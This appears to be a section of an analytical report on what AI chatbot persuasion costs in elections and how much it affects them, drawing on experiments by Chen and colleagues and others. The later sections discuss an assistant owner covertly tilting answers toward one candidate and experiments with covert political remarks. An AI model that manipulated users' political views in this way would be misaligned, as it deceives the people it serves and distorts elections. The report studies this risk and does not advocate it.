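Chen and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to find out whether a campaign would get more for its money from chatbots or advertisements. They began with two survey experiments. In the first, in December 2024, some of the 5,198 participants talked to a chatbot about in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy or an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 15.5 percentage points and the teacher's video by 15.7. Five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points.

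Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so the second experiment, run with 5,267 people in March 2025, used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Position argued | Effect of chatbot | Effect of advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition | 20.3 pp | 19.1 pp |
| The minimum wage should not rise to $15 | 12.5 pp | 9.7 pp |
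| Transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live | 6.0 pp | 9.8 pp |

Across the three policies, the two methods were level, with the advertisements ahead by a negligible 0.1 points. The comparison then came down to the cost of getting voters to pay attention:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect on that person

Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 points for both methods in a survey. (The tuition result after five weeks was nearer 7, but using 7 would make both methods cheaper by the same proportion.) Campaign professionals told them that YouTube advertisements which viewers can't skip had cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents each. People watching YouTube pay less attention than paid participants do, so Chen and colleagues cut the advertising effect to 1% of its survey value:

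advertising: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter

The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta's platforms on advertisements inviting people to talk to an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but people typed something in only 55 conversations. In March they added a $1 gift card. They spent $264.35 on advertisements and gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. Third, they recruited people through Prolific, the paid survey site. Running the model added about 5 cents to the cost of each conversation.

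| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, at 5 pp |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements with a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The 2026 journal version changed little. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the journal version's range is $48 to $75 and that its first experiment included 5,150 people.

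A "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who comes to support a tuition policy. Changing someone's choice of president is much harder, so these amounts don't measure the cost of winning a vote in a presidential race.

### One discount for advertisements, another for chatbots

Chatbots look cheaper mainly because of how Chen and colleagues converted survey effects into real-world ones. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often achieve very little and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They did not ask the experts about chatbots, and assumed that a chatbot would keep 100% of its survey effect.

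They acknowledge that this could overstate what chatbots achieve. The recalculation below shows that it matters a great deal. Only the first row comes from their paper.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertising | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertising, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | about $7 | about $340 to $530 |
| 14% for advertising, 50% for chatbots | about $7 | about $100 to $150 |
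| 1% for both | $100 | about $4,800 to $7,400 |

If advertising and chatbots keep the same share of their survey effects, advertising is 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a conversation costs that many times as much as one view of an advertisement. If advertising keeps 1% of its survey effect, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep at least 48% to 74% of theirs, depending on the recruitment method. If advertising keeps more than about 2%, chatbots cost more even if they keep their full effect.

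Chatbots arguably deserve the smaller discount, because a person who types replies must be paying some attention, while a YouTube viewer can look away until the advertisement ends. But the conversations on Meta were less substantial than those in the experiments. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who typed one message, whereas the median participant in their first experiment took four turns and typed about 100 words. In the gift-card trial, 59% of the people who opened the chat typed nothing, and at least 66 of the 168 gift cards went to them. Counting only people who typed at least twice raises the cost of that method from $53 to $73, even before any discount.

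The $7 figure for advertising is also implausibly low. The 5-point effect came partly from a three-minute video, but the price was for ordinary advertisements. The experts also estimated the effect one day after viewing, not five weeks after. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay that argues against alarm about AI and elections, puts spending on online campaign advertisements with Google and Meta at $1.35 billion during the 2024 presidential election. At $7 per vote, that spending would have won about 190 million votes, more than Americans cast.

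The dollar figures are therefore unreliable, but they show where the money goes. A conversation on Meta cost $3.68, of which 5 cents paid for the AI and the rest paid for attention. A free model would lower that cost only to $3.63. Even if better models now make chatbots 50% more persuasive than advertisements, the range in the second row falls only to about $230 to $350, still more than 30 times the cost of advertising.

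A campaign has to pay for an audience, but an AI company can reach the people who already use its assistant without recruitment costs. Each conversation would cost the company about 5 cents, the same as one view of an advertisement, and either method would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

#### How many voters each method could reach

Chen and colleagues also concluded that advertising is easier to expand than recruitment through Prolific. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which at their 1% discount would win 21,000 supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to win 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the gift-card advertisement and 73 typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters.

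That is more than YouTube would deliver, which does not fit well with their conclusion. But with a discount of 14% for both methods, the YouTube campaign would win 294,000 supporters and the Meta campaign about 8,000. Their conclusion about scale is therefore more convincing with equal discounts than with the ones they chose. A political campaign might also get a worse response than they did, because people are more willing to answer an invitation from a university.

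### A hypothetical close election

Suppose a candidate is on course to lose a statewide race by 2,000 votes out of two million, and the campaign tries to start conversations with a million voters. All the numbers here are invented, but the experiments make each of them plausible for some kind of contest. The figures in brackets show how many people or votes remain after each step.

| Step | Low values | High values |
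|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share reached | 1% (10,000) | 5% (50,000) |
| Effect on those reached | 2 pp (200) | 10 pp (5,000) |
| Share that lasts | 30% (60) | 60% (3,000) |
| Share that becomes votes | 50% (30) | 80% (2,400) |

If the rival does nothing, the campaign gains 30 votes in one case and 2,400, enough to win, in the other. No term differs by more than a factor of five between the two cases, but together the differences amount to a factor of 80. So people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about whether AI threatens elections.

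The low values suit a presidential race, where voters know the candidates, and the high values suit a little-known office or a ballot measure. Careful targeting can raise the effect even in a presidential race. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. If the 10,000 conversations in the low column benefited equally, the campaign would gain about 560 extra votes, compared with 30 in total without the targeting.

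#### Small elections

Winning a local election takes far fewer votes than winning a larger one. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion in debates, suggests that AI persuasion is cheap enough that groups with small budgets could afford to target races for local councils and district attorneys. It puts turnout in council elections at only about 15%.

At 15% turnout, a district of 40,000 eligible voters would have 6,000 votes cast, and a 1-point margin would be 60 votes. If each conversation has a 10-point effect and 60% of that effect lasts, a campaign that talks to eligible voters at random would need about 6,700 conversations to gain 60 votes, because most of the people it persuades won't vote. If it talks only to regular voters, 80% of whom turn out, it would need 1,250. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid on Meta, those 1,250 conversations would cost $3,300 to $4,600, which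 many local groups could afford.

But the group may not be able to buy that many conversations in such a small place. In the gift-card trial, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement typed two messages. At that rate, advertising to all 6,000 voters would produce about 53 conversations. The group would have to knock on doors or find another way to reach people, which would reduce its savings over an ordinary campaign.

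### When rival campaigns cancel each other out

If both candidates in the statewide race ran the campaign in the high column, each would gain 2,400 votes and the margin would stay at 2,000. Thousands of people would change their minds, but the same candidate would win.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much would cancel out. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4. If each talked to 10,000 voters, Harris would gain 210 supporters and Trump 140, a net gain of 70 for Harris. In Canada, the same calculation gives Poilievre 720 and Carney 500, a net gain of 220 for Poilievre. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that two campaigns of equal size would offset most of each other's gains.

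A rival can also limit the damage without its own chatbot by warning voters. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%. If such a warning reached everyone in the high column and worked equally well against persuasion about candidates, the 2,400 votes would fall to about 1,700.

It is hard to tell from real elections whether opposing campaigns cancel each other out or fail to persuade. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers found no effect on people's views of the candidates, their political participation or whether they voted. Because both sides' advertisements were removed, the result fits either explanation. Kalla and Broockman's near-zero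 estimates came from contact by only one side, so they suggest that persuasion is weak.

If AI conversations persuade voters more than ordinary campaign contact does, each campaign has a larger effect to offset, and any imbalance between rivals matters more. One side may have more money, better lists of persuadable voters or fewer qualms about using AI. The models may also argue better for one side. Liberal arguments had larger effects in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, but that result does not settle whether the models argue better for liberals.

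### Why sceptics expect little effect on results

Simon and Altay think warnings about AI and elections repeat an old pattern of panic over new technology. Their central argument is that voters already receive more political messages during a campaign than they can take in, so an AI-written message competes for attention with all of these as well as with sport and entertainment. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and AI isn't usually one of them. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7% used it for that.

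They also doubt that there is much unmet demand for misinformation. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen can already find plenty of material, and a real photograph with a false caption is enough. Better, cheaper fakes add little if the existing ones already satisfy the people who want them.

Even when messages reach people, their effects tend to be small. In the eight-month advertising experiment on two million American voters, people in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements, with little effect. Commercial advertising is not much more effective. According to a review that Simon and Altay cite, raising advertising spending by 1% typically increased sales by about 0.1%.

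Votes depend much more on other things, such as party loyalty, which many people form early in life and which shapes how they interpret later news. Social groups, income and the people around them also affect whether and how they vote. Simon and Altay would rather focus on direct threats to elections, such as laws that keep people from voting and the intimidation of election officials. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that careless use of AI by governments and the news media could do more harm than persuasion, by reducing trust in them.

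The argument about attention has held up best. Chen and colleagues had to show their first advertisement to more than 14,000 accounts to get 55 people to type a message, and eight weeks of covert arguments from an everyday AI assistant barely changed people's opinions. The argument about persuasiveness is now weaker. In July 2025, Simon and Altay cited Chen and colleagues as evidence that AI was not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages, but newer models have since been more persuasive than advertisements in the same kind of test.

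Simon and Altay also point out that the disruption people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. This is good evidence against the most extreme predictions but weak evidence about small effects, because nobody can rerun an election without AI, and a shift of 0.1 percentage points couldn't be detected in the result. Far fewer people also used chatbots in 2024 than do now.

### How a small effect could still matter

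Even when party loyalty explains nearly every vote, the few remaining voters can decide who wins. If 96% of voters always support their own party and are split evenly between two parties, the other 4% settle the result. Velez and colleagues similarly say that their own estimate, though small, could matter in a close election.

How often AI would change the winner depends on how often elections are very close. Suppose a candidate's margin without AI is equally likely to be anything from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win. If AI adds 0.2 points to the candidate's lead, it changes the winner only when the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.2 points. The chance of that is 0.2 ÷ 20, or 1%.

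Bad weather or a long queue can swing a close election. AI raises a further concern because the owner of a popular assistant could push voters towards the same party in every close race at once, while weather does not favour the same party everywhere. A rival campaign might not know this was happening, and so might not respond.

Suppose an assistant has a million users among the voters in the hypothetical state, and half of them read something in its answers that favours one candidate. If this raises support among those readers by 0.5 points, and the shares of the effect that last and become votes are the same as in the high column, the candidate gains 1,200 votes. That is half as many as the high-value campaign gained, from an effect a twentieth as large. In their benchmark comparison, Chen, Kalla and Le worry about outsiders as well as owners, warning that malicious actors who gained control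 of systems people rely on for political advice could use them for mass persuasion.

Hidden remarks might move a presidential race by less than half a point, since the covert assistant had very little effect even on a less familiar subject. Velez and colleagues point out that, instead of pushing one policy, a company could tilt answers on many subjects towards the left or right, but that this would give auditors more places to look.

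Wider use of chatbots could change these numbers more than better arguments would. In October 2026, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. If that rose to 40%, five times as many people could see answers that favor one candidate, which would have the same effect on the vote as making each answer five times as persuasive. If the answers were balanced, wider use would not help either candidate.

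Chatbots may also become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them, as Chen and colleagues expect, but the evidence so far is thin. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).
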